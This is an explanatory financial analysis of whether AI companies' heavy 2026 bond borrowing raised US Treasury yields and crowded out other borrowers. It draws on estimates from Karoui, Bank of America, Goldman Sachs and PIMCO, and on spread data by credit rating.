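If the ten-year Treasury yield and the ten-year swap rate both rise by 30 basis points, something, such as a hint from the Federal Reserve, has changed investors' view of interest rates in general. If the Treasury yield rises by 30 basis points and the swap rate by only 20, investors have become less willing to hold Treasuries in particular.

### Two mechanisms

AI companies could raise Treasury yields by selling bonds that investors prefer to Treasuries. The journalist Felix Salmon, quoted by 24/7 Wall St., asked why anyone would lend to the government at less than 5 percent if Alphabet paid 6. In the August podcast *Could the AI Debt Problem Create the Next Financial Crisis?* (Patterson and Mallaby), Sebastian Mallaby gives the example of a 40-year Meta bond that yielded 1.4 to 1.8 percentage points more than the 30-year Treasury. If a fund sells Treasuries to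 buy this bond, the yield on Treasuries rises until someone else is willing to hold them.

Long bonds put more pressure on yields than short ones because their prices fall further when interest rates rise, and investors want to be paid for that risk. Bond traders measure this sensitivity as duration. In February, *How AI debt financing impacts duration supply and interest rates*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas article by De Vere, Ramaswamy and Searls, estimated that the roughly $300 billion of highly rated AI bonds Wall Street forecast for 2026 could carry as much interest-rate risk as $360 billion of ten-year debt, or about an eighth of the risk from the Treasury's own sales. By June, Srini Ramaswamy had raised the estimated share to about 15 percent, according to Reuters' *AI building boom ripples through inflation-hit Treasury market* (2026).

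A dollar of AI debt also adds more interest-rate risk to the market than a dollar of bank debt. Banks sell many fixed-rate bonds, but they usually use swaps to turn the fixed payments into floating ones, which takes interest-rate risk back from investors. Data-center owners want fixed payments, so they keep them. Those with floating-rate loans from private lenders use swaps to fix their payments, which adds still more risk to the market. Market participants told the Dallas economists that such swaps may have added the equivalent of $50 billion or more of ten-year bonds in the last quarter of 2025.

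AI could also raise yields without any of this switching. Building data centers adds to the country's investment, and if saving doesn't grow to match, the real interest rate that keeps the economy in balance must rise. It makes little difference which company issues bonds, or whether the builder issues any. A December 2025 column on Zawya cites a calculation by Jason Thomas of the investment firm Carlyle that American companies borrowed the equivalent of 15 percent of GDP from investors in earlier decades, but supplied them with 22 percent of GDP between 2009 and the pandemic. Companies supplied this money by hoarding cash, buying back shares and paying special dividends, and it helped to fund the government's growing debt. Spending on data centers may now use up that money.

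The two mechanisms should leave different traces:

| | Investors switch to AI bonds | Investment outgrows saving |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the yield that rises most | Term premium | Expected short-term rates |
| Treasury yield compared with the swap rate | Rises | Little change |
| Timing | When investors learn of bond sales | When investors learn of spending plans |
| Effect if companies paid in cash | Small | Much the same |

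Expected short-term rates rise in the last column because the Federal Reserve would have to set higher rates to keep the extra spending from causing inflation. Karoui's figures for the spring are therefore good evidence that switching played a small part, but they don't rule out AI as a cause of the other 38 basis points.

The distinction also matters for policy. According to Mallaby, Bessent suggested in August that AI companies sell medium-term bonds instead of long-term ones. That would reduce the interest-rate risk that investors have to absorb, but it would not ease a shortage of saving.

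### Yardeni, Nomura and Bank of America

In January, before the war and most of the year's bond sales, Torsten Slok of Apollo warned that competition from corporate bonds could push up the Treasury's borrowing costs (Ma, 2026, *As U.S. debt soars past $38 trillion, the flood of corporate bonds*). Yields then rose, although the oil shock that followed would probably have raised them anyway.

Ed Yardeni made the best-known version of the argument in August. He argued that companies had sold so many bonds that investors should have demanded wider spreads, but spreads had barely moved. He concluded that the bond sales had raised Treasury yields instead. "Capital flowing into corporate bonds is capital not flowing into Treasuries," he wrote, in a note quoted by Ma. He also pointed out that private foreign investors had bought a net $390 billion of American corporate bonds over 12 months, compared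 with $329 billion of Treasury notes and bonds, according to Axios.

This reasoning assumes that heavy bond issuance must have moved some price. If lenders had plenty of money, as in the elastic case of the loanable-funds model, spreads would stay narrow and Treasury yields could rise for other reasons. Yardeni's charts would then show the same narrow spreads and higher yields.

Another difficulty is that AI companies' borrowing is small relative to the Treasury market. They borrowed roughly $500 billion in the first nine months of 2026, less than 2 percent of the almost $32 trillion of marketable Treasuries that investors hold. If investors regarded hyperscalers' bonds as nearly interchangeable with Treasuries, spreads would stay narrow, but the new bonds would add little to the combined supply. If investors don't regard them as interchangeable, the borrowing should do more to widen AI companies'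 own spreads and less to raise Treasury yields. In September, MSCI's *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* (2026) argued that this was starting to happen, with hyperscalers' bonds competing less directly with Treasuries as their spreads widened toward ordinary investment-grade levels. MSCI, which provides indexes and risk models, made an exception for funds that track a combined index of government and corporate bonds, since these have to make room for both.

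The Japanese bank Nomura estimated that tech companies' borrowing equaled 25 percent of the Treasury's bond issuance, five times as much as a year earlier, according to Mark (2026), in *AI borrowing is getting so big it's pushing Treasury yields higher*. Nomura also warned that long corporate bonds might eventually make the Treasury reconsider how much long-term debt to sell. The 25 percent figure measures supply, so calculating an effect on yields would also require an estimate of how much more yield investors want for each extra dollar of bonds.

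Bank of America estimated that the surge in corporate bond sales had added about 0.3 percentage points to the ten-year yield in 2026. That is equal to at least half of the yield's rise between January and mid-August. On a $400,000 mortgage, a rise from 7 to 7.3 percent adds about $80 to the monthly payment. The estimate covers all corporate borrowing, so AI's share of the effect would be smaller.

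Bank of America's estimate is hard to reconcile with Karoui's decomposition, in which the entire term premium had risen by only 0.13 points by late May. The two estimates could both be right if the term premium rose a lot over the summer, and PIMCO wrote in August that it had increased. But corporate bonds would then have to account for most of that increase, at a time when investors were also worrying about government debt.

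### Who sold Treasuries

If investors are switching from Treasuries to AI bonds, their Treasury holdings should fall while their holdings of company debt rise. BNY, a bank that keeps securities for other institutions, reports in *Hyperscaler issuance tests long-end UST demand* (2026) that holdings of long-term Treasuries fell from mid-June until late summer. Banks fit the pattern well, cutting their Treasury holdings by 12 percent while increasing their holdings of investment-grade company debt by 9 percent.

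Pension funds, endowments and similar owners don't fit this pattern. They also cut their Treasury holdings, but they were the only group that did not increase its holdings of company debt, so they must have put the money somewhere else. Investment managers increased their Treasury holdings by more than 50 percent, from a smaller base. Some of the banks' sales may also have been hedging. A bank that buys a long corporate bond often sells a Treasury of similar length to cancel out the interest-rate risk. These sales add to the pressure on Treasuries, but they don't mean that the bank has become less willing to hold them.

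Treasury auctions also weakened slightly. Since April, the government had sold its 30-year bonds at slightly higher yields than traders expected just before each auction. Bids for 20- and 30-year bonds had slipped relative to the amount on offer but were still within their historical range. BNY concluded that hyperscalers' bonds might be having a modest effect on demand for long Treasuries. Yulia Alekseeva of MissionSquare Investments told Axios that she saw upward pressure on long-term yields but did not expect a wholesale move out of Treasuries, because the corporate market was too small to absorb one.

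Yardeni's figures on foreign investors have another possible explanation. PIMCO found that both private investors and official institutions such as central banks were buying fewer Treasuries in 2026 than in previous years. It thought the most likely reason was that other countries' government bonds had become competitive. A Japanese insurer, for instance, could earn more on a ten-year Japanese government bond than on a Treasury once it had paid to hedge against a fall in the dollar. Foreign investors who keep their money at home for this reason would be buying fewer Treasuries even without AI borrowing.

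The Treasury provided a rough test of whether the supply of long bonds affects yields. On 19 August it announced that it would at least double its planned purchases of its own 10- to 30-year debt. The 30-year yield fell to 5.194 percent, its biggest one-day decline since the previous October, according to Singh (2026), in *Long-Term Yields Come Down Briefly, but at What Cost*. If investors accepted lower yields because they expected fewer long bonds, they should demand higher yields when they expect more. But they may have reacted partly to the signal that Bessent was prepared to fight higher yields. Rebecca Patterson, Mallaby's co-host, thought falling oil prices might have helped too. Singh expected the effect to fade, and by October yields were higher than before the announcement.

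### Karoui's six bond sales

In September, Karoui tested the switching mechanism more directly with an event study, which compares prices just before and just after a piece of news. AI borrowing and Treasury yields both rose in 2026, along with many other things, so the year's totals alone can't show that the borrowing raised yields. Few of those other things are likely to have changed on the day of a bond sale.

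To test whether AI borrowing raises Treasury yields, Karoui used the six AI bond sales that had surprised investors, judging by the falls in the prices of the borrowers' existing bonds. Investors expect ordinary bond sales, so prices adjust in advance. If AI bonds displace Treasuries, Treasury yields should also have jumped at the time of the six surprise sales.

Karoui looked at three measures. The nominal yield would reflect any effect of the borrowing, but also everything else that happened that day. The term premium excludes changes in expectations about the Federal Reserve, as far as the model can identify them. The swap spread shows whether investors were selling Treasuries in particular. Across the three, Karoui found little evidence that the unexpected borrowing had raised Treasury yields, TMTPost reports. He still allowed for the second mechanism, in which investment outgrows saving.

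How much this proves depends on how large an effect the test could have detected. Bank of America's estimate provides a yardstick. By July, investment-grade companies had sold about $360 billion more bonds than a year earlier. If those extra bonds raised the ten-year yield by 30 basis points, an unexpected sale of $25 billion should raise it by about 2 basis points, and by less if investors had expected part of the sale.

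An effect of two basis points would be hard to detect. Suppose the ten-year yield moves by about 6 basis points on a typical day for unrelated reasons. Averaging over six sales reduces this noise to 6/√6, or about 2.4 basis points, so researchers could confidently distinguish an effect from chance only if it were nearly 5 basis points or larger. An effect of that size would mean that the year's extra bonds had raised the ten-year yield by about 0.7 percentage points. On these assumptions, the result for nominal yields is good evidence against the boldest claims about AI borrowing, but Bank of America's estimate could still be correct.

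Swap spreads are a sharper test because they usually vary much less from day to day. If they typically move by 1 basis point, six sales are enough to detect an effect smaller than that. The swap-spread evidence is probably the most persuasive part of Karoui's case. However, the Dallas economists describe data-center owners using swaps to fix their payments, which raises the swap rate relative to the Treasury yield and could hide a move out of Treasuries. De Vere and colleagues thought they could already see signs of such swaps in February, although one of their three measures pointed the other way.

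The choice of events might also hide an effect on Treasury yields. A company's bonds may fall after a huge sale because investors had not expected so many bonds, or because the extra debt makes the company look riskier. Nervous investors tend to buy Treasuries, which would lower Treasury yields while displacement was raising them.

An event study also misses effects that happen slowly or in advance. If a hyperscaler announces spending plans in April and sells bonds in July, investors may sell Treasuries in April, and the July sale would contain little news. A bank may take weeks to rearrange its holdings. According to Pound Sterling Live (2026), Lloyds Bank reported in August that, over periods of 20 days or more, changes in the extra yield on hyperscalers' long bonds seemed to come before changes in the real interest rate that markets expected for the five years beginning five years ahead.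 Lloyds took this as a sign that AI companies' demand for capital was affecting long-term rates generally. But the extra yield and the real rate might both respond to the same news about AI spending at different speeds, and the relationship was clearest around turning points, which are few in any one year.

### Evidence on saving and investment

Karoui's concession leaves the second mechanism possible, and the rise in real yields gives it some support. Jonathan Hill of Barclays told Reuters that long-term inflation expectations would normally rise sharply in an inflation scare, but in 2026 they had stayed fairly contained while real yields rose. He thought this fit an AI boom that increases demand for capital immediately and may reduce inflation later by making workers more productive.

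It is also consistent with a simpler explanation. If investors expect the Federal Reserve to raise rates enough to control inflation after an oil shock, real yields rise while long-term inflation expectations stay the same. Larger government deficits can have the same effect.

In a July commentary published by Advisor Perspectives (2026), PIMCO tested the second mechanism by looking at long-term yields in the days around large AI model releases since 2023. If investors thought AI would raise the real interest rate, these yields should have risen on news of better models. Instead, both real and nominal yields tended to fall. This counts against the popular idea that AI will raise interest rates by making the economy grow faster. It is less relevant to the claim that building data centers uses up saving, because investors learn what AI can do from model releases but usually learn about spending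 plans on other days.

In *Big Tech Debt and UST Yields*, a September newsletter post, ACEMAXX-ANALYTICS (2026) rejects the idea of a shortage of saving, because banks create deposits when they lend. It suggests that investors' willingness to bear long-term interest-rate risk may be scarce instead. This is a fair objection to the crudest versions of the argument, including Yardeni's sentence about where capital flows. But new deposits don't provide more electricians or transformers, so near full employment they may just raise inflation and interest rates.

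### Deficits, oil, the Federal Reserve and hedge funds

The federal government is borrowing nearly $2 trillion a year, several times as much as the AI companies. Mallaby thinks Bessent has the problem backward and that the government's deficit is raising interest rates for AI companies and slowing the build-out the administration wants. Patterson agreed that fiscal policy mattered more, and said AI debt was adding to yields at the margin.

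The deficit better explains why yields are high than why they rose in 2026, unless it grew or investors became more worried about it. Investors already knew in January that the government would borrow heavily, while AI companies' borrowing more than doubled. According to ACEMAXX-ANALYTICS, the Financial Times' Alphaville blog calculated in September that hyperscalers accounted for about half of the year's increase in new long-term debt, adjusted for duration. But Alphaville judged AI borrowing too small to explain the rise in yields, partly because the stock of Treasuries was still growing faster than the stock of corporate bonds. Worry about the deficit may well have increased also. Government debt passed $40 trillion in August, and PIMCO wrote that rising debt remained central to investors' concerns, although Wilding and Balls, also at PIMCO, later discounted it as a cause.

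The timing fits energy prices as a cause, since yields began rising when the war started. But in the seventh month of the war, PIMCO noted in a commentary on Advisor Perspectives that oil prices had followed the usual course for such a shock while Treasury yields had risen notably. Stable breakeven inflation suggests that oil affected yields mainly through expectations about the Federal Reserve.

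Expectations for the Federal Reserve's policy rate changed a great deal. The Fed kept the rate at 3.5 to 3.75 percent until September, when it raised the range by a quarter of a percentage point. In late August, after a speech by the Fed's chairman, Kevin Warsh, markets expected increases totaling about 0.6 percentage points by the middle of 2027. In Karoui's decomposition, changes in rate expectations account for most of the spring rise in yields.

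A brief period of higher policy rates has little effect on a ten-year yield, though. If the policy rate were 0.6 points higher for two years and then returned to its earlier path, its ten-year average would rise by only 0.12 points. Expected Federal Reserve policy could explain a full percentage point rise in the yield only if investors expected higher rates for most of the decade. They might expect this because of persistent inflation, permanent deficits or years of heavy investment in AI. So even if the rise in yields comes entirely from higher expected short-term rates, it may be partly due to AI.

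Hedge funds could have made yields rise further and faster. Axios reports that foreign central banks and finance ministries have become less willing to buy Treasuries, which leaves more of the market to hedge funds. Oxford Economics also describes a shift toward buyers who are more sensitive to price. Many hedge funds buy Treasuries with borrowed money and have to sell quickly if borrowing becomes more expensive. Yardeni QuickTakes' *AI-Led Economic Boom Driving Yields Higher In US* gives the example of investors who had borrowed cheaply in yen to buy bonds elsewhere and had to close out those positions when the Bank of Japan raised its policy rate. Neither Axios nor Yardeni's site gives a figure for the resulting sales of Treasuries. PIMCO also saw some downward pressure on yields, because many traders had bet on higher yields and would need to buy bonds to close their bets.

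## Whether AI borrowing has widened credit spreads for riskier companies

Companies pay a credit spread on top of Treasury yields when they borrow. Those who argued in October that AI borrowing was crowding out other borrowers also cited wider spreads for riskier companies, reasoning that lenders who bought AI bonds had less money left for everyone else. Spreads in the high-yield market widened between spring and autumn, but nearly all of the change came from CCC bonds, which make up about a tenth of that market.

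### Spreads by rating

The ICE BofA indexes are a standard measure of the average spread at each rating. The February to May readings come from weekly notes on high-yield bonds by Informa Connect (2026), an events and publishing company. The June readings come from Options Analysis Suite's *Bond Indices* (2026), Rimrock Macro's *US HY Single-B OAS* (2026) and Rimrock Macro's CCC page. The October figures come from MarketWatch's *CoreWeave's AI bonds tumble, raising red flags for the wider market* (2026) and EconoTimes' *U.S. High-Yield Bond Yield Gap Widens 39 Basis Points Since 2025* (2026). The long-run averages come from YCharts' *US High Yield CCC or Below Option-Adjusted Spread* and its pages for B bonds, BB bonds and the whole high-yield index. All figures are in basis points.

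| 2026 | Investment grade | BB | B | CCC | All high yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 February | – | 171 | 312 | 898 | 287 |
| 13 March | 93 (month's high) | 206 | 360 | 978 | 328 |
| 8 May | – | 173 | 307 | 920 | 281 |
| Mid-June | 74 | – | 303 | 957 | 266 |
| 13–20 October | 87 | – | – | 1,267 | 333 |
| November | 89 | – | – | Above 1,200 | 324 |
| Long-run average | – | 342 | 520 | 1,108 | 519 |

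The March investment-grade figure and the 4 November figures of 89 and 324 come from a Goldman Sachs report that Wallstreetcn summarized. EconoTimes' *CCC Bond Spreads Top 1,200 Basis Points as Credit Stress Splits* (2026) gives the CCC figure for late November.

CCC spreads rose by 3.7 percentage points between early February and mid-October, from below their long-run average to above it. Investment-grade spreads rose by 13 basis points between June and October, from a very low level. Cambridge Associates' *Should Credit Investors Be Concerned About Rising AI-Related Debt Issuance?* notes that in January they were the narrowest since the global financial crisis. Even in late November, according to EconoTimes, they were narrower than they had been about three-quarters of the time since that crisis.

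The average high-yield spread also rose, mostly because it includes CCC bonds. Between 8 May and 13 October it rose 35 basis points, from 281 to 316, while the CCC spread rose 347. *2026 Outlook Webinar Slides*, prepared by the credit research firm CreditSights in November 2025, lists CCC bonds as $151 billion of a $1,444 billion high-yield market. At that weight, CCC bonds alone would have added 36 basis points to the average. They have lost value since, so their weight is probably smaller. If it was 8 percent, they added 28 basis points, and spreads on BB and B bonds widened by about 8 basis points on average.

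The average then rose by another 17 basis points in the week to 20 October. Even if BB and B bonds accounted for all of that rise, their spreads were less than 30 basis points wider than in May and still narrower than in March. Ordinary junk-rated companies were therefore paying spreads well below the long-run average at the height of the October debate.

In the autumn, CCC spreads were 38 percent wider than in May, while BB and B spreads had barely moved. A general shortage of money should widen spreads across all three ratings, as happened in March after the war with Iran frightened investors across the market. Between early February and mid-March, BB spreads widened by 20 percent, B spreads by 15 percent and CCC spreads by 9 percent.

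Bloomberg's high-yield index, which measures spreads differently and gives much lower figures for CCC bonds, suggests that the weakest companies' troubles began earlier. The CCC spread on that index rose from 609 basis points in mid-February to 729 in late May, according to MetLife's *Markets Hit an AI Inflection Point* (2026) and *Navigating the AI Credit Divide*. BB and B spreads narrowed slightly over the same months.

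Companies rated BBB should be among the first to suffer if AI bonds are using up lenders' money, because they sell bonds to the same investors as the hyperscalers and are less safe. Their average spread was 106 basis points in November 2025, according to CreditSights, and 93 in mid-June. It was 99 in early September, according to the *ICE BofA BBB US Corporate Index Option-Adjusted Spread* (2026) from FRED, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis' data service. By late October these companies' bonds yielded 6.03 percent, according to EconoTimes' *ICE BofA BBB Corporate Index Yield Stood at 6.03% on Oct. 27* (2026). Treasury yields had by then passed 5 percent. So borrowing had become more expensive for a typical BBB company, mainly because Treasury yields had risen.

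### CoreWeave and the hyperscalers

Some AI companies' own borrowing costs rose far more. In April, CoreWeave sold $2.75 billion of bonds with a 9.75 percent coupon. Econbrowser's *Insurance for AI Hyperscaler Debt, et al* (2026) quotes an Economist article that put the bonds' yield at 10 percent in July. On 14 October they traded at 81 cents on the dollar and yielded more than 15 percent, MarketWatch reports, and the company's shares fell 15.5 percent that day. S&P rates CoreWeave in the B category, but Brian Therien of the brokerage Edward Jones said its bonds were trading more like CCC bonds.

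Insuring CoreWeave's debt against default for five years cost 881 basis points a year in mid-October, or $881,000 a year for $10 million of bonds, up from 547 basis points at the end of June. Investors can estimate the probability of default from this price. If lenders would recover 40 cents on the dollar, the insurer would lose 60 cents, so a premium of 8.81 percent a year covers a default risk of about 14.7 percent a year, or a little over one half over five years. A few days later, The Economist put the probability above 60 percent, which would require a price of about 1,100 basis points on the same assumption. The true probability is probably lower, because insurers also charge for bearing the risk.

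CoreWeave said that its signed orders would more than cover its debt payments, but it may still have difficulty refinancing its bonds when they mature. David Royal, chief investment officer of the financial company Thrivent, said of such borrowers that "you can't refinance it at 15%."

The hyperscalers are much safer, and all of them pay far lower rates. Still, Slok pointed out that the cost of insuring their debt had risen by September. In October, Menzie Chinn, who wrote the Econbrowser post, asked whether the industry could borrow enough to cover the gap between its cash flow and its planned spending.

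Hyperscalers have also had to offer more to sell new bonds. According to Wallstreetcn, Amanda Lynam, a credit strategist at Goldman Sachs, found that AI companies paid an average new-issue concession of about 18 basis points in early November, while other companies paid less than 7. The AI companies' concession was more than double the average of about 8 basis points they had paid since the beginning of 2025. EconoTimes put it at 18 to 20 by late November. On a $25 billion bond, 18 basis points cost the issuer $45 million a year.

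The figure for other companies is more relevant to crowding out. Income Research + Management's *Monthly Fixed Income Market Update* (2026), from a bond manager, found an average concession of 3.7 basis points on investment-grade bonds in the first seven months of 2026, up from 3.3 in 2025. If companies outside AI were paying 6 or 7 basis points in November, their concessions had risen by perhaps 3 basis points, or $300,000 a year on a $1 billion bond. The supply of AI bonds could well have caused that, but so could nervousness about the midterm elections, after which the S&P 500 fell 4.4 percent in a day. The two firms may also measure concessions differently.

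### Why expensive AI debt is not crowding out

When Amazon or CoreWeave has to offer lenders more, that company bears the extra cost, not other borrowers. If an AI company delays a data center because of the higher cost, more money is left for other borrowers.

An AI company's spread can also widen because the company has become riskier, even when lenders have plenty of money. Karoui (2026) explained this in *What Would The Merton Model Say About AI Capital Spending?* using a standard theory of corporate debt. Shareholders keep whatever is left after a company pays its debts, and they can lose no more than their shares are worth. Lenders get at most what the company owes them, however well it does.

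Suppose a company has assets worth 100 and owes 60. It puts everything into a project that is equally likely to end up worth 160 or 40, so the average is still 100. Lenders receive 60 if the project succeeds and 40 if it fails, or 50 on average. Shareholders receive 100 or nothing, which also averages 50, up from the 40 they had before. The gamble has moved 10, on average, from lenders to shareholders. New lenders will want a wider spread before they finance such a project.

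Karoui thought this was happening at the hyperscalers. Their shares had beaten the S&P 500 in the spring, while their long bonds had done worse than other companies' long bonds. A glut of new bonds could also have caused the bonds' weak performance, but it would not explain why the shares beat the index.

Average spreads include both AI companies and other borrowers. CoreWeave's April bond is about 0.6 percent of the B-rated market by CreditSights' figures, so when its spread widens by roughly 4.5 percentage points, the average B spread rises by 2 or 3 basis points even if other companies' spreads don't change. As AI companies make up more of each index, a wider average will be weaker evidence that other companies are paying more to borrow.

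AI companies can crowd each other out, though. A fund manager who limits how much AI debt the fund holds may reach that limit with Amazon's bonds and have no room for CoreWeave's. In that case, the hyperscalers' borrowing would partly explain CoreWeave's 15 percent yield. MarketWatch's account gives more support to the simpler explanation that investors feared CoreWeave had borrowed too much too quickly.

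Trouble at an AI company can also spread to unrelated companies. Funds that lose money on one bond sometimes sell others to raise cash or reduce risk. Craig Manchuck, a portfolio manager at Osterweis Capital Management, said the fall in CoreWeave's bonds was "shaking the market a bit", and it may partly explain the 17-basis-point rise in the high-yield average that week. This harms other borrowers, but the harm comes from AI companies' losses and would continue even if AI companies stopped borrowing.

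### Three explanations for wider CCC spreads

The rise in CCC spreads has at least three possible causes. High interest rates may have made weak companies more likely to default. AI products may be taking customers from indebted software companies. Or AI companies may have sold so many bonds that investors have less money to lend to weak borrowers. Only the third would be crowding out. Each cause should affect different companies at different times.

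| Cause | Companies whose spreads should widen most | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Default risk from high rates | Companies with floating-rate loans, or with cheap old debt that they must soon replace | As yields rise and old debt comes due |
| AI competition for software companies | Software companies with a lot of debt, mostly in the loan market | On news of better AI products |
| Supply of AI bonds | Companies whose bonds most resemble AI companies' bonds, rated A or BBB and with long maturities | Around large bond sales |

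### High interest rates

Many companies borrowed cheaply in 2020 and 2021 and must replace that debt at much higher rates. Karoui's *U.S. Corporate Issuers Can Digest Higher Refinancing Costs* measures how much more they would pay by comparing the coupons on bonds that mature in 2027 and 2028 with the market yields on 26 August for bonds of the same rating.

Most companies could afford the difference. The median investment-grade company earned about six times its interest bill, and the median high-yield company about three times. BB companies were better placed than investment-grade ones in one respect, because most had already replaced their low-rate debt. They usually sell bonds with shorter maturities, while some investment-grade companies still had long bonds from the years of low rates.

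CCC companies were the exception. Karoui estimated that the coupons on their maturing bonds could double. For example, if a company earns 100 a year, pays 70 in interest, and has to refinance half of its debt at double the rate, its interest bill would rise to 105, more than it earns. Lenders who expect this will demand an even wider spread or refuse to lend. Karoui made his estimate before most of the autumn rise in Treasury yields, so these companies probably face a larger increase now.

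The gap between CCC and B bonds also widened around the time interest rates rose. In mid-June the spread on CCC bonds was about 6.5 percentage points wider than on B bonds. According to MarketWatch's *This signal from the corporate bond market has historically preceded big drawdowns* (2026), the gap between their yields reached 8 points on 24 September and exceeded 9 in early November. The Federal Reserve raised rates in September, and the ten-year Treasury yield rose by roughly half a percentage point or more between late August and mid-October. MarketWatch found that the gap had also reached 8 points in 1999, 2000, 2008, 2015 and 2020, so it can get that wide without AI borrowing.

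Default forecasts give this explanation only limited support. JPMorgan expects the default rate on leveraged loans to rise from 1.96 percent in October to 4.5 percent in 2027, 金融界 reports, but the rate on high-yield bonds to rise only from 2.63 to 2.75 percent. Leveraged loans usually have floating rates, so higher short-term rates immediately raise those borrowers' interest payments.

The increase in defaults that JPMorgan forecasts is small compared with the rise in CCC spreads. As a rough calculation, if lenders lose 60 cents on each dollar that defaults, an extra 3.5 percentage points of spread would cover about $6 of additional defaults a year for every $100 of CCC bonds. Because these bonds are a tenth of the high-yield market, that would raise the default rate for the whole market by about 0.6 percentage points, compared with the 0.12 points JPMorgan forecasts.

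Investors may have been reacting to defaults that had already happened. JPMorgan's default rate was 1.97 percent in January, according to MetLife, and a rise from there to October's 2.75 percent would be large enough to explain their reaction. But MetLife's *Focus on High Yield* attributes 0.69 percentage points of the default rate to DISH DBS alone, and MetLife does not expect the company's bondholders to lose anything. If the October figure includes DISH, the default rate at other companies had hardly risen. CCC investors therefore seem to expect worse than JPMorgan does, or to want higher returns for the same risk. In a Bloomberg survey that 金融界 cites, more than 90 of 100 respondents expected low-rated companies to have a higher default rate at the end of 2027.

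### Competition from AI

AI can make a software company's debt riskier by offering its customers a cheaper substitute. Private equity firms bought many software companies with borrowed money, expecting subscriptions to bring in steady revenue for years. If AI cuts that revenue short, lenders may not be fully repaid.

By mid-February 2026, technology companies had the widest spreads of any industry in Bloomberg's high-yield index because investors worried about disruption from AI, according to MetLife. Octus, a credit news service, reported that investors sold off loans to software companies, including the security firm McAfee, and that loans to companies with the most debt and the greatest exposure to AI fell furthest. State Street's *AI Is Becoming a Credit Cycle Story* argues that the selling went too far because investors did not distinguish between companies that AI might destroy and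 those that would survive it.

In his May article, Karoui reported that among B-rated software loans, those to companies owned by private equity firms did worse than those to other companies. He found the same gap across the whole market when he compared loans with the same industry and rating. He concluded that investors had become less confident that private equity owners would rescue their companies. A general shortage of lenders' money would not easily explain the gap, because it should have hurt both groups about equally.

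In June, PIMCO went further and warned that a "credit loss cycle is upon us", according to ThinkAdvisor's *PIMCO Warns a Wave of Defaults Is Coming for Low-Quality Borrowers* (2026). It expected AI to disrupt companies in older industries too, particularly those with a lot of debt. These companies would pay more to borrow because of AI, but limiting AI companies' bond sales would help them only if it also slowed the technology.

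Competition from AI is a better explanation for trouble in loans than for the autumn rise in CCC bond spreads. Software companies have borrowed more in the loan market, and MetLife thought this was why high-yield bonds had held up better in February. Karoui made the same distinction in July in *A Growing Divide in Leveraged Finance*, and blamed weaknesses in loans on high rates, careless lending and the concentration of software companies. PIMCO's *Narrowing the visibility gap in defaults* (2026) found defaults building up faster in direct lending, the main form of private credit, than in high-yield bonds. The software scare also came months before the largest rise in CCC spreads, so although it may have contributed, something else must have changed in the late summer.

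### The supply of AI bonds

CCC spreads widened by hundreds of basis points, while BBB spreads were narrower in September than they had been the previous November. If AI bonds were taking lenders' money from other companies, spreads should have widened most for investment-grade companies and least for CCC ones, whose bonds many of Amazon's lenders are not allowed to hold.

In his June article on Treasury yields, Karoui looked for supply pressure by comparing spreads on long and short bonds. Lenders normally want a wider spread on a long bond than on a short one, and for hyperscalers that gap had grown. He thought investors were demanding more "exactly where issuance has been heaviest". At other companies outside finance, the gap had shrunk. Hyperscalers were thus paying extra on 30-year bonds because of the supply of such bonds, but railroads and drug makers apparently were not.

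This test may be flawed. Karoui also found that 30-year bonds made up a smaller share of other companies' bond sales than they had in years. When few railroads sell long bonds, investors who want them will accept a narrower spread. If railroads avoided long bonds because they expected hyperscalers to have filled the market, then AI borrowing displaced them even though their spreads stayed narrow. They may equally have chosen shorter bonds to avoid paying high Treasury yields for 30 years. Spreads alone cannot show which explanation is right, and it would help to know whether the companies raised the same amount of money in shorter bonds.

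The weeks around the midterm elections were a severe test of whether heavy bond issuance widens spreads. Lynam counted $67 billion of bonds sold by the five hyperscalers in about a week, well above CFi.CN's count. Investment-grade spreads were 87 basis points on 20 October and 89 on 4 November. The two readings may come from slightly different indexes, but a large effect on the average would still be visible. Lynam expected spreads to widen further and slightly exceed their March high of 93 by early December, but Brill put them below 80 at the end of November.

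The junk market had a smaller test in April. Companies had sold $85 billion of junk bonds in 2026 by 10 April, 29 percent more than at the same point in 2025, according to Informa Connect. That week's deals included one from CoreWeave. Four weeks later, BB, B and CCC spreads were all narrower than on 10 April. The market was recovering from the war scare, which may have hidden some upward pressure on spreads from the new bonds, but BB and B spreads were also back to about their February levels.

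In another note in his series, Karoui also found only limited signs of broad disruption in corporate credit despite the sharp rise in AI borrowing. He did find supply pressure when he compared dollar and euro bonds, but that comparison covered Amazon and Alphabet themselves. PIMCO has a stake in AI debt, but index figures from other sources are consistent with his finding, and PIMCO has been willing to warn about CCC companies.

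AI borrowing could still have harmed the weakest borrowers indirectly, by raising investment-grade yields. Investment-grade bonds yielded 5.37 percent in May 2025, according to EconoTimes, and 5.91 percent on 20 October 2026. At the higher yield, a fund that needs to earn 6 percent no longer has to hold many CCC bonds. But if investors gave up risky bonds for this reason, they should also have sold some B bonds, and B spreads should have widened more than they seem to have.

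AI borrowing may also have made CCC companies riskier by raising Treasury yields. Spreads would widen because lenders charge more when they expect a company to struggle with its interest bill, but the cause would still be the rate channel. The direct effect is probably small compared with the other pressures on these companies. If a CCC company's coupon doubles from 7 to 14 percent, the 0.3 percentage points that Bank of America attributed to all corporate bond sales would account for about 4 percent of the increase.

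High interest rates therefore best explain the pattern in CCC bonds, and fear of AI competition adds to it in software. Some of the widening remains unexplained, and AI bond sales could account for a small part of it. But if the supply of AI bonds had widened CCC spreads by 3.7 points, it should also have had a clear effect on BBB bonds, and no such effect is visible.

### Goldman Sachs' estimate

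In an August note, Goldman economists Jessica Rindels and David Mericle estimated that AI borrowing had raised companies' borrowing costs by 0.05 percentage points and perhaps reduced investment outside AI by $10 billion, according to Axios. A company that borrows $100 million would pay an extra $50,000 a year. The $10 billion is about 0.2 percent of all private fixed investment in 2025.

The two figures imply that each percentage point on borrowing costs reduces other investment by $200 billion. This looks reasonable beside the Congressional Budget Office's estimate that a rise of one point in the ten-year Treasury yield lowers private investment by 4.6 percent, which would be about $250 billion. The ratio makes it easy to see what larger effects on borrowing costs would mean:

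| Rise in other companies' borrowing costs because of AI | Investment lost |
|---|---|
| 0.05 points (Goldman Sachs, August) | $10 billion |
| 0.1 points | $20 billion |
| 0.3 points (Bank of America's estimate for all corporate bond sales) | $60 billion |
| 0.5 points | $100 billion |

The calculation assumes that investment falls in proportion to the rise in costs, but investment might fall faster if a large rise made whole classes of projects unprofitable. The calculation also works badly for CCC companies, because many of them would have to stop borrowing before paying 3.7 points more. But these companies owe only about $150 billion in bonds, so even a severe shortage of credit for them would have a limited effect on national investment.

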